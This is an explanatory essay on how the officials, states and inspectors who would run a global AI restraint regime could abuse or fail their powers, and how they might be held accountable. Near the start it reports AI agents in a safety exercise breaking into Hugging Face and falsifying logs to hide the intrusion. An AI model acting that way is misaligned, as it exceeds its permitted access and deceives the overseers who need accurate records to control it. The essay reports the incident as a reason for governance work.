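# Keeping the governments and institutions that would run a global AI restraint regime accountable and well-intentioned

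## What would a global regime for restraining AI do, and who would run it?

A global AI restraint regime is a set of rules, bodies and enforcement powers that states would use to jointly limit or stop the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). None exists as of December 2026. Proponents want an international authority that can inspect data centres, refuse permission for new AI systems and act against governments that cheat. National leaders, members of a governing council, the head of an agency, inspectors and technical staff would hold those powers. Here, "overseers" means all of these people.

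If such a body could halt AI development anywhere, what would make its decision-makers trustworthy? People have long asked the same about kings, generals and secret police, but this job demands unusual strength. To serve its purpose, the regime would have to be strong enough to overrule a great power or a very rich company, and it could use that strength for other ends.

States might still want a global regime because they fear losing control of AI systems. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, during a safety exercise nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, then falsified logs to try to hide it. But a government has little reason to stop alone if it expects its rival to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*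 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### The powers in one draft agreement

A draft treaty from November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a good running example because it sets out, article by article, what a restraint regime would do. MIRI is an American non-profit that regards artificial superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

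The draft's central limits are set in amounts of computation. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over until its output improves, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The total number of FLOP is a rough measure of a training run's size (10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros). The draft measures hardware speed against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit format.

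| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission necessary |
| New training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| A cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

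The chip limit backs up the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, such a cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored range in about a week, but reaching the forbidden range would be impractical. The ban would constrain developers immediately, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, already took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but people could keep using existing models.

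A developer who wanted to train in the monitored range would first hand over all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the training in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an official whitelist. If the model later showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause. Governments would have 120 days to find their larger chip clusters and gather them into declared facilities. The agency would coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory onwards.

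None of this would work for long if researchers kept finding methods that need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model of DeepSeek-V3's size with a run of 10^24 FLOP one year later. The draft would therefore have states prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, the checks parties use to establish that others are keeping the agreement. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services could keep track of it.

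Members would first use export controls, diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions against violators and states that stayed outside the treaty. If those failed, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offending project by other means. Under the treaty's definitions, any AI development that breaks the training limits without the agency's authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that broke the limits in this way would therefore face the treaty's most serious charge before anyone had shown what it intended.

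Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. Even good numbers would go out of date as methods improve, so someone needs the discretion to lower a threshold, remove a technique from the whitelist or declare a project harmless. A bad overseer could do damage mainly through this discretion.

### From citizens to inspectors

Economists and political scientists call a party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. (This sense of "agent" long predates the AI one.) The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, as a surgeon knows more than the patient. In a restraint regime, most people would be both principal and agent. Council members would be agents of their governments, and the council would be the principal of the agency head. The agency head's technical staff would understand chips and models far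 better than diplomats do.

Citizens are, in theory, at the top of this chain. American voters can replace their president, but Chinese citizens have no comparable vote. People elsewhere, such as Kenyans and Brazilians, would be subject to an Executive Council on which they might have no representative, because its only initial members would be the United States and China. Citizens have little power to misuse, although voters tired of the burdens could back a leader who promised to break the agreement.

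National governments would do most of the regime's work within their own borders, which would give them registers of chips, knowledge of who has dangerous skills and perhaps new search powers. A government could use these against dissidents or companies it dislikes. It could also hide its own AI project while demanding full openness from others. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their draft, including the centralised infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, are open to authoritarian abuse, but maintain that an unrestrained race would be worse.

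The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), and appoints and can recall the agency head. Each member can veto the agency's decisions. The council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, and transfers of chip-making equipment between members need its consent. If a third country wanted to build its own chip factories, Washington or Beijing could refuse, citing the danger of a breakout, when its real aim was to protect its own manufacturers. The draft also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely where it cannot verify compliance. That power could plausibly be used in a trade dispute.

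The council oversees the Coalition Technical Body, the agency proper, and its Director-General. The Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit and the boundaries of forbidden research when delay would pose a security risk, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. The Director-General also judges which activities are safe enough to exempt, and an exemption can permit training above 10^24 FLOP. A corrupt Director-General could exempt a favoured laboratory's project by calling it medical technology. The Director-General can also create and disband technical divisions, including the one for legal compliance, even though that division might need to investigate the Director-General.

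Inspectors have the least formal authority but see the most. They read training code and handle data that may include trade secrets and medical records. An inspector could sell what he learned, pass it to his own country's intelligence service, or delay a competitor's project by repeatedly finding faults. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses some of these risks by providing for access logs and forbidding inspectors to take storage devices out of the building, but the logs don't address the risk that an inspector sees a violation and doesn't report it.

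### Alignment, accountability and capture

In AI research, an "aligned" system is usually one that pursues the goals its makers intended. The word can also describe people and institutions. An official is aligned to the extent that he or she acts for the purposes the power was given to serve. An American inspector who finds an illegal training run at an American site and reports it is well aligned with the agreement. A colleague who looks away out of patriotism is badly aligned with it, even if she is a decent person and serves her own government well.

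Accountability is other people's ability to learn what an official did, demand reasons and impose consequences. The Director-General is accountable to the council for exemptions if the council receives the file on every exemption, can question the Director-General about it and can dismiss a Director-General whose answers are poor. If the council lacks any one of these abilities, the others lose most of their value. For example, a council that can dismiss officials but never sees the files will not know whom to dismiss. Officials are also always accountable to particular people. A Director-General could be fully accountable to the American and Chinese governments but not at all to the billions of people whose countries have no seat.

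An official can be well-intentioned without being accountable, like a conscientious judge with life tenure. A selfish official may behave well for years because others are watching. A regime's officials should be both well-intentioned and accountable, partly because either can fail without warning.

An institution is captured when a state, firm or faction it was meant to restrain gains control of it. This could happen to the agency that keeps the whitelist of permitted training techniques. Experts on those techniques mostly work for AI companies, so the agency would recruit from the companies, and some of its staff would hope to return to them. Over time, even without bribery, the agency might approve one company's methods quickly and hold up its rivals' methods for further study.

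### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has adopted anything like the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will did not exist. There has been plenty of diplomacy since then, but almost none of it has produced binding commitments.

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess evidence and publish reports, which, under the panel's founding resolution, should not prescribe policy. On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose obligations on every member state, but the briefing created none, and either the United States or China could veto any resolution that followed.

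Two days before that briefing, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", the nearest thing to a proposal for a restraint agency. The Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, though some press reports say 22 states. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa among them, and says the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The signatories want independent evaluations, shared reporting of serious incidents, and mandatory tests before companies release advanced models. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together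 when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison may make the proposal sound stronger than it is. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. It also does not ask anyone to slow down, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account based on reporting by Politico. Convening governments when a system becomes dangerous is a much weaker power than forbidding its training.

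Talks between Washington and Beijing have a longer and rougher history. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where American officials hoped to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said that Chinese officials naturally took any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, after both governments were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems.

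In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The official wording, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces from both sides, commits them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but sets no limit on any model. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree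 on which were grave enough to pass on.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord. It also covers only companies, so it does not restrain the government that might one day sit on a council.

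Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump then met China's president, Xi Jinping, and the Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. For now, the two countries have a set of promises that depends heavily on their leaders. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but Trump has two years left in office.

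## How could the people in charge go wrong?

An arrangement that rests on the goodwill of two presidents can fail when either man changes his mind, but overseers could also fail without any ill will. A Director-General might exempt a friend's training run as a favour, or exempt the same run in good faith because her staff misread the code. Either way, a dangerous model gets through, but the remedies differ. Requiring a second signature on every exemption, or threatening prison, might stop a corrupt official, while an honest one needs better engineers and more time.

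A remedy for one failure can also make another worse. Requiring a second signature makes corruption harder, but it slows an honest agency down in an emergency. Wide discretion lets a competent agency keep up with new techniques, but it also allows corrupt officials to favour their friends.

Outsiders will often struggle to tell bad motives from incompetence, because a dishonest official has an incentive to pass off a favour as a mistake. One clue is who benefits from the mistakes. Inspectors who delay American and Chinese projects about equally are probably short of staff, but if they nearly always delay one side's projects, they are probably acting in bad faith.

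| Failure | How it happens | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders entrench themselves | They turn chip registers and the tracking of researchers on their opponents | Motive |
| Leading states exempt themselves or suppress rivals | They decide who gets chips and whom to inspect | Motive |
| Companies capture the agency | They supply its experts and much of its information | Motive, helped by staff who depend on the companies |
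| The mandate spreads to ordinary computing | Dangerous AI needs less and less hardware | Mostly competence, sometimes ambition |
| Staff put procedure before purpose | Following the rules becomes the measure of success | Competence |
| The agency fails to act | Members deadlock, or officials wait for proof | Either |

### Why rival states have no neutral referee

Governments already regulate dangerous industries without owning them. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, uses these examples in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately slowing or steering AI development. In his model of domestic regulation, a company that wants to take a risky step submits a safety case, a documented argument that the step is safe, to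 a government regulator. The regulator reads the company's secrets, keeps them from its competitors, and decides whether the company may proceed.

The companies can keep competing, and the regulator never controls a powerful AI system itself. A corrupt regulator could still block one company and favour another, but it would have no advanced AI of its own to overpower anyone with. Carlsmith accepts that the power to halt or permit AI development is worrying in itself, but governments have long had this power over other new technologies.

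This model fails between rival states because nobody is neutral. Suppose an American laboratory asks an international agency for permission to build its next system. To judge the safety case, the agency's staff need to see the laboratory's algorithms. If some of the staff are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the US government will assume that the Chinese government gets the algorithms at once. The Americans would lose their lead, and the leaked methods would also speed up any secret project running on chips that the inspectors have missed, which would shorten the time for which the pause could hold.

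Carlsmith considers several options, some of which concentrate power. States could pool their methods, perhaps in one joint project, but then the leading state would lose its advantage and the body that decides whether development may proceed would also own the technology. Or one country or coalition could use AI to gain overwhelming military superiority, impose limits on everyone else and give its rivals no part in judging its own systems. Carlsmith is especially worried about this option, even if the coalition is democratic. States could also stop development and approve nothing further. They would not have to share secrets, but he thinks fewer would join a regime with no path to approval. He mentions AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral evaluators as possible solutions, without claiming that either would work.

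The MIRI draft avoids much of this problem by banning large training runs. Some of it remains because inspectors representing both the US and China would still oversee medium-sized runs, and the Director-General would presumably want an even closer look before exempting a large one.

### Policing research

Research on better algorithms is harder to police than chips. Carlsmith cites a rate of progress close to the MIRI draft's, with the computation needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped advancing, a secret project with a tenth of their computation would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it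 up again.

A dozen people improving a training method in an office are much harder for an inspector to detect than a large data centre. Carlsmith thinks that a determined government could deter most such work within its own borders by outlawing it, as governments already outlaw research on chemical weapons. But the American and Chinese governments would each also want to know that the other was not secretly sponsoring the work, and both would worry about everybody else. To be highly confident, they would presumably have to watch what large numbers of researchers say, write and run on their computers. Carlsmith calls the apparatus this would require "extremely scary", and much more so than the monitoring of chips.

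Scher and colleagues expect something milder, since they intend their research ban to be narrow and would avoid invasive checks. The disagreement is partly about how much certainty states would demand. Interviews and whistleblowers might well expose a programme that employed hundreds of people, but they cannot prove that no small one exists. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computation, which overseers would tighten as algorithms improved, could hold for at least a few years, but that a pause of several decades may not be achievable. If he is right, overseers determined to make a long ban work would face growing pressure to spy on researchers, even if their intentions were good.

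### Leaders, leading states and companies

A leader could use these powers to stay in office. Suppose a president puts scientists who support the opposition on the list of people to watch, denies chips to companies that fund it, and exempts his own security services on grounds of national security. The services would then have the country's best AI for surveillance and propaganda, while his opponents would have worse tools than before. Each step would make him harder to remove, which would make the next step safer. The end point is lock-in, when nobody can remove the people in power. This would be easier in a country whose courts and elections were already weak.

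*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against even a global pause that worked, because the machinery for enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny by an unacceptable amount.

Leading states would also have strong reasons to cheat. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a debate with a supporter of a pause posted on the forum LessWrong, Anima Labs contributor antra argues that AI differs from weapons of mass destruction because it is useful in secret. A missile deters other states only if they know about it, but a government could secretly use a forbidden AI model every day to plan its budget or break codes. The states that ran the inspections would have the best chance of cheating undetected, since they would know what inspectors look for.

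They could also hold their rivals back openly. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing (renting computers in other people's data centres) could detect and deter AI projects in countries that stayed outside. This answers the worry that a halt is pointless unless everyone joins. But the same control would let the coalition keep India's or Brazil's technology industry permanently dependent on it.

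Companies have less force but more expertise. Antra expects lobbying from two directions: AI companies would press for whatever made them the most money, and industries that AI threatened would press for restrictions regardless of the danger. An agency could give in to either without breaking any rules. It could favor AI companies, for example, by asking for more evidence before every restriction. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that governments which set too high a standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which gained from similar delays. AI companies would benefit whether the official asking for more evidence was captured or merely cautious.

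### Uranium, chips and home computers

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with uranium controls, which most of the world accepts. Critics reply that chip controls would intrude on far more people. Uranium in large quantities is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can stop at the power station, so they never need to check on the households that use the power. The same AI chips can train a forbidden model, forecast the weather, read X-rays or help with homework, so somebody has to look at what users are doing to find the forbidden uses. The critics say nobody knows how to detect only the dangerous uses and leave everyone else's privacy intact, so controls on chips end up affecting all the people and businesses that rely on them.

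The MIRI draft partly addresses this objection by exempting holdings of up to 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Households, schools and most small firms own far less, so the agency would have no reason to inspect their machines.

But most people who use AI send their requests to data centres, which inspectors would be watching. Under the draft, inspectors would begin by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, which they might be able to do without reading anybody's messages. If the agency later wanted to distinguish harmless from harmful uses of existing models, it would have to look much more closely. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually allow finer control with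 fewer inspections, but they say that technical alternatives to physical access are still at an early stage.

If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the exemption would also have to shrink by two-thirds each year. From 16 H100s, the limit would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of one H100 after four years, which is about one home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

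The exemption protects ordinary users only as long as the research ban keeps algorithms from improving. At the recent pace of progress, an agency would before long have to either police researchers harder or inspect more computers, including those in homes.

### How a mandate spreads

The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, expects any AI regulator's reach to keep growing. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, though the figure could be from threefold to thirtyfold. Each year, therefore, more countries and companies can afford AI of any given power. A treaty between the United States and China might cover almost every important developer today, but to control equally powerful AI later, the regulator would have to keep adding countries and kinds of hardware. It would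 have no obvious place to stop, because no clear line separates AI from other software. Hanson adds that regulators have often widened their scope even when technology and public opinion had not changed.

His tenfold figure probably exaggerates the speed of this for a regime like MIRI's, which restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. Cheaper answers don't by themselves let anyone train a new model, so the better guide is the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training, which is still fast.

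Hanson thinks that regulating only the most powerful systems of the day, and freeing others from the rules as they fell behind the frontier, might make sense if the frontier kept moving. If the agency held it still, more developers would reach it every year and come under the rules.

Hanson also thinks that such a regime would in effect require a world government, and states have mostly given global regulators little more than the power to scold. States have slowed, though not stopped, the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government, but far fewer people can obtain plutonium than computers. He further argues that regulation works best against concrete harms in a stable industry, and works badly when it starts from vague fears about a technology that is still changing. The Hugging Face break-in has made the fear of AI agents escaping control less vague, but the technology is changing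 as quickly as ever.

Officials can widen a mandate with good intentions. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore describe in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) how international bodies that set out to train foreign police forces found that professional police need professional courts and prisons. The courts need trained lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and by the end the outsiders are rebuilding a society. An AI agency could similarly expand its oversight from chips to cloud accounts to programming tools, with a good reason at each stage.

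### When staff serve the procedure

Barnett and Finnemore also explain how conscientious officials can defeat their own organisation's purpose. They sort the causes of such failures by whether they are internal or external to the organisation, and whether they are material or cultural. For example, departments may fight over budgets, member states may block the best policy, or the organisation may copy a structure that outsiders admire, whether or not it works. Barnett and Finnemore focus on failures caused by the staff's own rules and habits, which they call pathologies. A bureaucracy has authority because it applies general rules and expert knowledge, but relying on these can also lead it to act against its purpose.

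One risk is that officials make the rules their goal. In countries recovering from war, UN officials came to treat elections as the sign of a successful mission and held them even when the evidence suggested it was too early. In Bosnia, the elections ratified the ethnic separation that outside powers had intervened to prevent. An AI agency could similarly report many completed inspections while developers moved to methods that the inspections didn't cover.

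A related problem is applying one rule everywhere. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund prescribed much the same budget cuts and high interest rates as it had in Latin America, even though the Asian governments had not been overspending. It later admitted that this had made matters worse. A FLOP limit on training runs has the same problem, because it treats two runs of the same size alike even if one is far more dangerous.

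Exceptions can cause just as much trouble. Barnett and Finnemore borrow the phrase "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Officials debate a small departure from the rules, decide the risk is acceptable and allow it. They then allow it again with less debate, until new staff don't know that anyone ever thought it risky. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that the UN's refugee agency relaxed its rule on safe and voluntary return in this way, although they knew of no study that had looked for the pattern in international organisations. The Director-General's exemptions could easily follow the same pattern, with months of argument over the first exemption for a very large training run and only a few hours' discussion of later ones.

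Organisations also go wrong when they hear little from outside. Barnett and Finnemore cite the anthropologist James Ferguson, who found that a World Bank report on Lesotho described a country that historians and geographers would hardly recognise, but whose problems were exactly the ones the Bank knew how to solve. An AI restraint agency would get even less useful feedback, because success would mean that a disaster didn't happen. After ten years without a disaster, its staff could not easily tell whether they had prevented dangerous AI, whether it had never been close, or whether someone was building it where they hadn't looked.

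An agency can also go wrong when its departments disagree about what its job is. In Bosnia, some UN officials put neutrality first and others put protecting civilians first, which led to a series of contradictory policies. In an AI agency, safety researchers would want powerful models to study, while enforcement staff would want to lock them away.

Barnett and Finnemore claim only that bureaucracies are prone to these pathologies, and their examples illustrate them without measuring how common they are. But the examples suggest that hiring people of good character would not be enough, because many of the officials involved were following their training and rulebooks.

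### Failing to stop, and failing to restart

An agency can also fail by doing nothing. Its inspectors might find a forbidden project and report it promptly, but a council member might block any response because the project was its own. Barnett and Finnemore quote the political scientist Robert Keohane's observation that international organisations often follow bad policies because they are too weak to choose better ones.

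Antra is even more pessimistic, and claims that committees have only done good work on questions that were uncontentious or out of the public eye. Stopping AI development would be both contentious and public. Antra also thinks that governments are less capable now than at almost any time since the Second World War, and that professional politicians would take over any careful plan as soon as the public was frightened. These sweeping claims have little evidence behind them, and the post's author calls the conversation casual and "not especially rigorous". The author replied that a pause could still create good incentives if people worked out the details well before a crisis, but came away warier of pausing.

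The opposite failure is to keep the restrictions after they have stopped being useful. Hanson objects to the word "pause" because the rules would last as long as regulators kept expressing concern. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, where the suspension of part of the nuclear power industry after the 2011 Fukushima accident began as a temporary measure. Antra argues that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to lift, and that rational developers would foresee this. If so, the fear of a permanent ban would give them a reason to start cheating early.

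Carlsmith supports restraint but warns against demanding formal proof that AI is safe before lifting it. In each year of delay, about 0.75 per cent of people die, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the early years of a pause would easily meet that threshold, but later ones might not. An overseer who kept the ban in place once delay no longer met that threshold would be doing harm, but would probably get less blame for it than for approving a system that went wrong.

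## Who oversees the overseers, and does the chain ever end?

Somebody would have to judge whether an overseer had kept a ban in place too long or exempted a laboratory as a favour. The MIRI draft gives this job to the Executive Council, which can recall the Director-General. But council members can be corrupt or mistaken too. If a court supervised the council, someone would have to supervise the judges, and so on. Since the number of supervisors is finite, it seems that whoever is last in the chain must go unsupervised.

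The Roman poet Juvenal famously asked who would guard the guards themselves. Some five hundred years earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the design of rules and institutions, took up Juvenal's question in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He thought Juvenal was too pessimistic, because the chain of guards can end in several ways.

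### How a chain of guards can end

Hurwicz explains that even well-designed rules need enforcement. Some economists conclude that a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, enforces itself. Hurwicz replies that they have counted only the legal moves. Even if the rules for AI training permits made an honest application more profitable than any other kind, a company could still bribe the inspector, or skip the application and train its model on hidden chips.

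On his account, enforcement succeeds when people do better by keeping the law than by breaking it. Whether they do can depend on how others behave, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing from honesty when everyone else cheats. The same treaty might therefore hold or collapse depending on whether governments expect one another to comply.

Machines can replace some guards. Hurwicz mentions parking lots where devices slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit. The chips in the MIRI draft, which could be disabled remotely, would work in much the same way, but somebody would hold the codes, and somebody else would have to watch that person.

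A more promising idea is for guards to watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without a fourth. Hurwicz assumes that each guard keeps the one he watches honest, but the circle would be useless if all three agreed to split the treasure.

A circle should therefore work best when the guards distrust each other. American and Chinese inspectors, for example, would be glad to catch each other's governments cheating. But both governments would benefit from using the council's powers to keep Brazil from building chip factories, so neither would have much reason to object. The circle protects outsiders only if at least one of the guards has a reason to take their side.

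Voters can also turn the chain of oversight into a circle. Police officers keep order among the citizens, elected officials supervise the police, and the citizens can vote the officials out. If voters remove one official for corruption, the next has a selfish reason to stay honest. Under a global regime, this arrangement would leave out everyone without free elections and everyone whose government had no seat on the council.

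Ambition can also give unelected officials a reason to expose corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The case advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. Hurwicz names neither the agency nor the country, and he calls this sort of evidence "casual empiricism", so the example shows that a corrupt chain can break but not how often. Investigators who depended on the Director-General for promotion would have less reason to expose corruption than these officials did.

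Finally, some people enforce rules because they believe in them. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they exist, though they may be rare. Plato's character assumed that all guardians were like this, and Juvenal assumed that none were. Intervenors have to influence other people, so they need power, money, charm or public respect as well as good intentions. An honest inspector can't stop others from taking bribes if nobody reads the inspector's reports.

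None of these solutions works for every rule. Hurwicz's example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities never managed to enforce effectively. Whether a rule is enforceable depends partly on what people think of its aims, so a restraint regime with excellent overseers could still fail if most researchers and companies despised it.

### When dismissal is enough of a threat

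Hurwicz shows that self-interest can keep an official honest, but not how strong the incentive has to be. Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) and John Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) help with this. Both use economic models of elections in which a politician is a selfish agent whom voters can dismiss. A simplified version of their reasoning applies to any official.

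Suppose an official earns *w* each year and values next year's income at *d* times this year's, where *d* is less than 1. She now has a chance to abuse her position for a gain of *g*. If she does, there is a probability *q* that others will catch her and remove her at the end of the year.

If she keeps her job, her future income is worth *dw* + *d*²*w* + *d*³*w* and so on, which adds up to *dw*/(1 − *d*). The abuse puts that income at risk with probability *q*. She therefore stays honest when

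*g* ≤ *q* × *dw*/(1 − *d*)

If *w* is 1, *d* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, her future in the job is worth 9, and a 50% chance of losing it costs her 4.5 on average. So the threat of dismissal deters abuses worth up to four and a half years' pay. The same condition holds if the opportunity comes back every year.

The deterrent is quite sensitive to the details of the job:

| Change from the example | Largest abuse that dismissal deters |
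|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Nobody can remove her until the end of a four-year term, and she acts in its first year | 3.3 |
| She could earn 0.8 a year in another job | 0.9 |
| The chance of catching and removing her is 0.1 | 0.9 |
| She is in her last year | 0 |

Outside earnings would matter a great deal for an AI agency, because a dismissed official loses only the difference between this job and her next one. If AI companies paid engineers more than the agency did, dismissal would not punish an engineer who cared mainly about money. Barro makes the same point about politicians, arguing that voters can control them only if office is more attractive than ordinary work. Daron Acemoglu's *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2017) describe the main idea as giving politicians "just enough rents", or benefits from office, to make them fear losing it.

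Voters therefore have to tolerate some self-enrichment, or pay higher salaries, to keep politicians from taking everything they can. This is why Barro concludes that elections give the public only partial control. Higher salaries strengthen the threat of losing office, but they also encourage people to spend more effort competing for the job. More frequent elections strengthen the threat too, but holding them costs money. Using rough figures for American state and local government, Barro estimates that the best interval between elections is two to three years. This is perhaps most useful as a sign that elections shouldn't be held as rarely as possible.

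The threat of dismissal doesn't work on an official who is about to leave anyway. Barro discusses a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to pay a pension only if the official behaves well in the final term. Political parties can also help, because a party that wants to win the next election has a reason to restrain a retiring leader. Ferejohn adds that the problem can spread to earlier terms. If voters know that they can't control a politician in her last term, they won't elect her to it. The term before then becomes her last, and the same reasoning applies. He avoids this by assuming that the competitors have no fixed end date, which is usually true of parties.

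A Director-General with a single fixed term would have neither a party nor the hope of reappointment to give her a reason to behave well. A large pension that she would forfeit for misconduct could provide that reason instead, if somebody could still investigate her after she left. The pension would do much less to restrain a national leader who was already rich or didn't intend to leave office.

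### Abuses that prevent removal

Barro assumes that politicians have no control over how elections are run. This is reasonable for a mayor who takes kickbacks on road contracts, but it is the assumption most likely to fail for the people at the top of a restraint regime, because abusing the regime's powers might make them harder to catch or remove.

Suppose a Director-General wants to give a friend's laboratory an exemption, which would be worth 2 to her. If the chance of her being caught and removed is 0.5, her expected loss is 4.5, so the exemption isn't worthwhile. But the MIRI draft allows her to disband the agency's legal compliance division. If doing this first lowers the chance to 0.1, her expected loss falls to 0.9 and the exemption becomes worthwhile. To outsiders, disbanding the division might look like an ordinary reorganisation.

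The danger is greater when a leader could gain permanent power. A national leader who follows the rules might have an 80 per cent chance of staying in office each year. With the same *w* and *d*, his expected future years in office are worth about 2.6, compared with 9 if he could make himself impossible to remove. He might try to do this by using the regime's registers of chips and researchers against his opponents. If he would lose office by failing, the attempt is worthwhile for him when its chance of success is above about 29 per cent, since 29 per cent of 9 is 2.6. A selfish leader would therefore try even if the attempt failed two times out of three and he stole nothing along the way.

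Paying him more wouldn't help. Doubling the value of office doubles both the 2.6 and the 9, so he still needs the same chance of success. Prison might help, because if failure also brought a punishment as bad for him as losing ten years in office, he would need about a 66 per cent chance of success. But the courts would have to remain independent of him throughout the attempt, and he would know to undermine them first.

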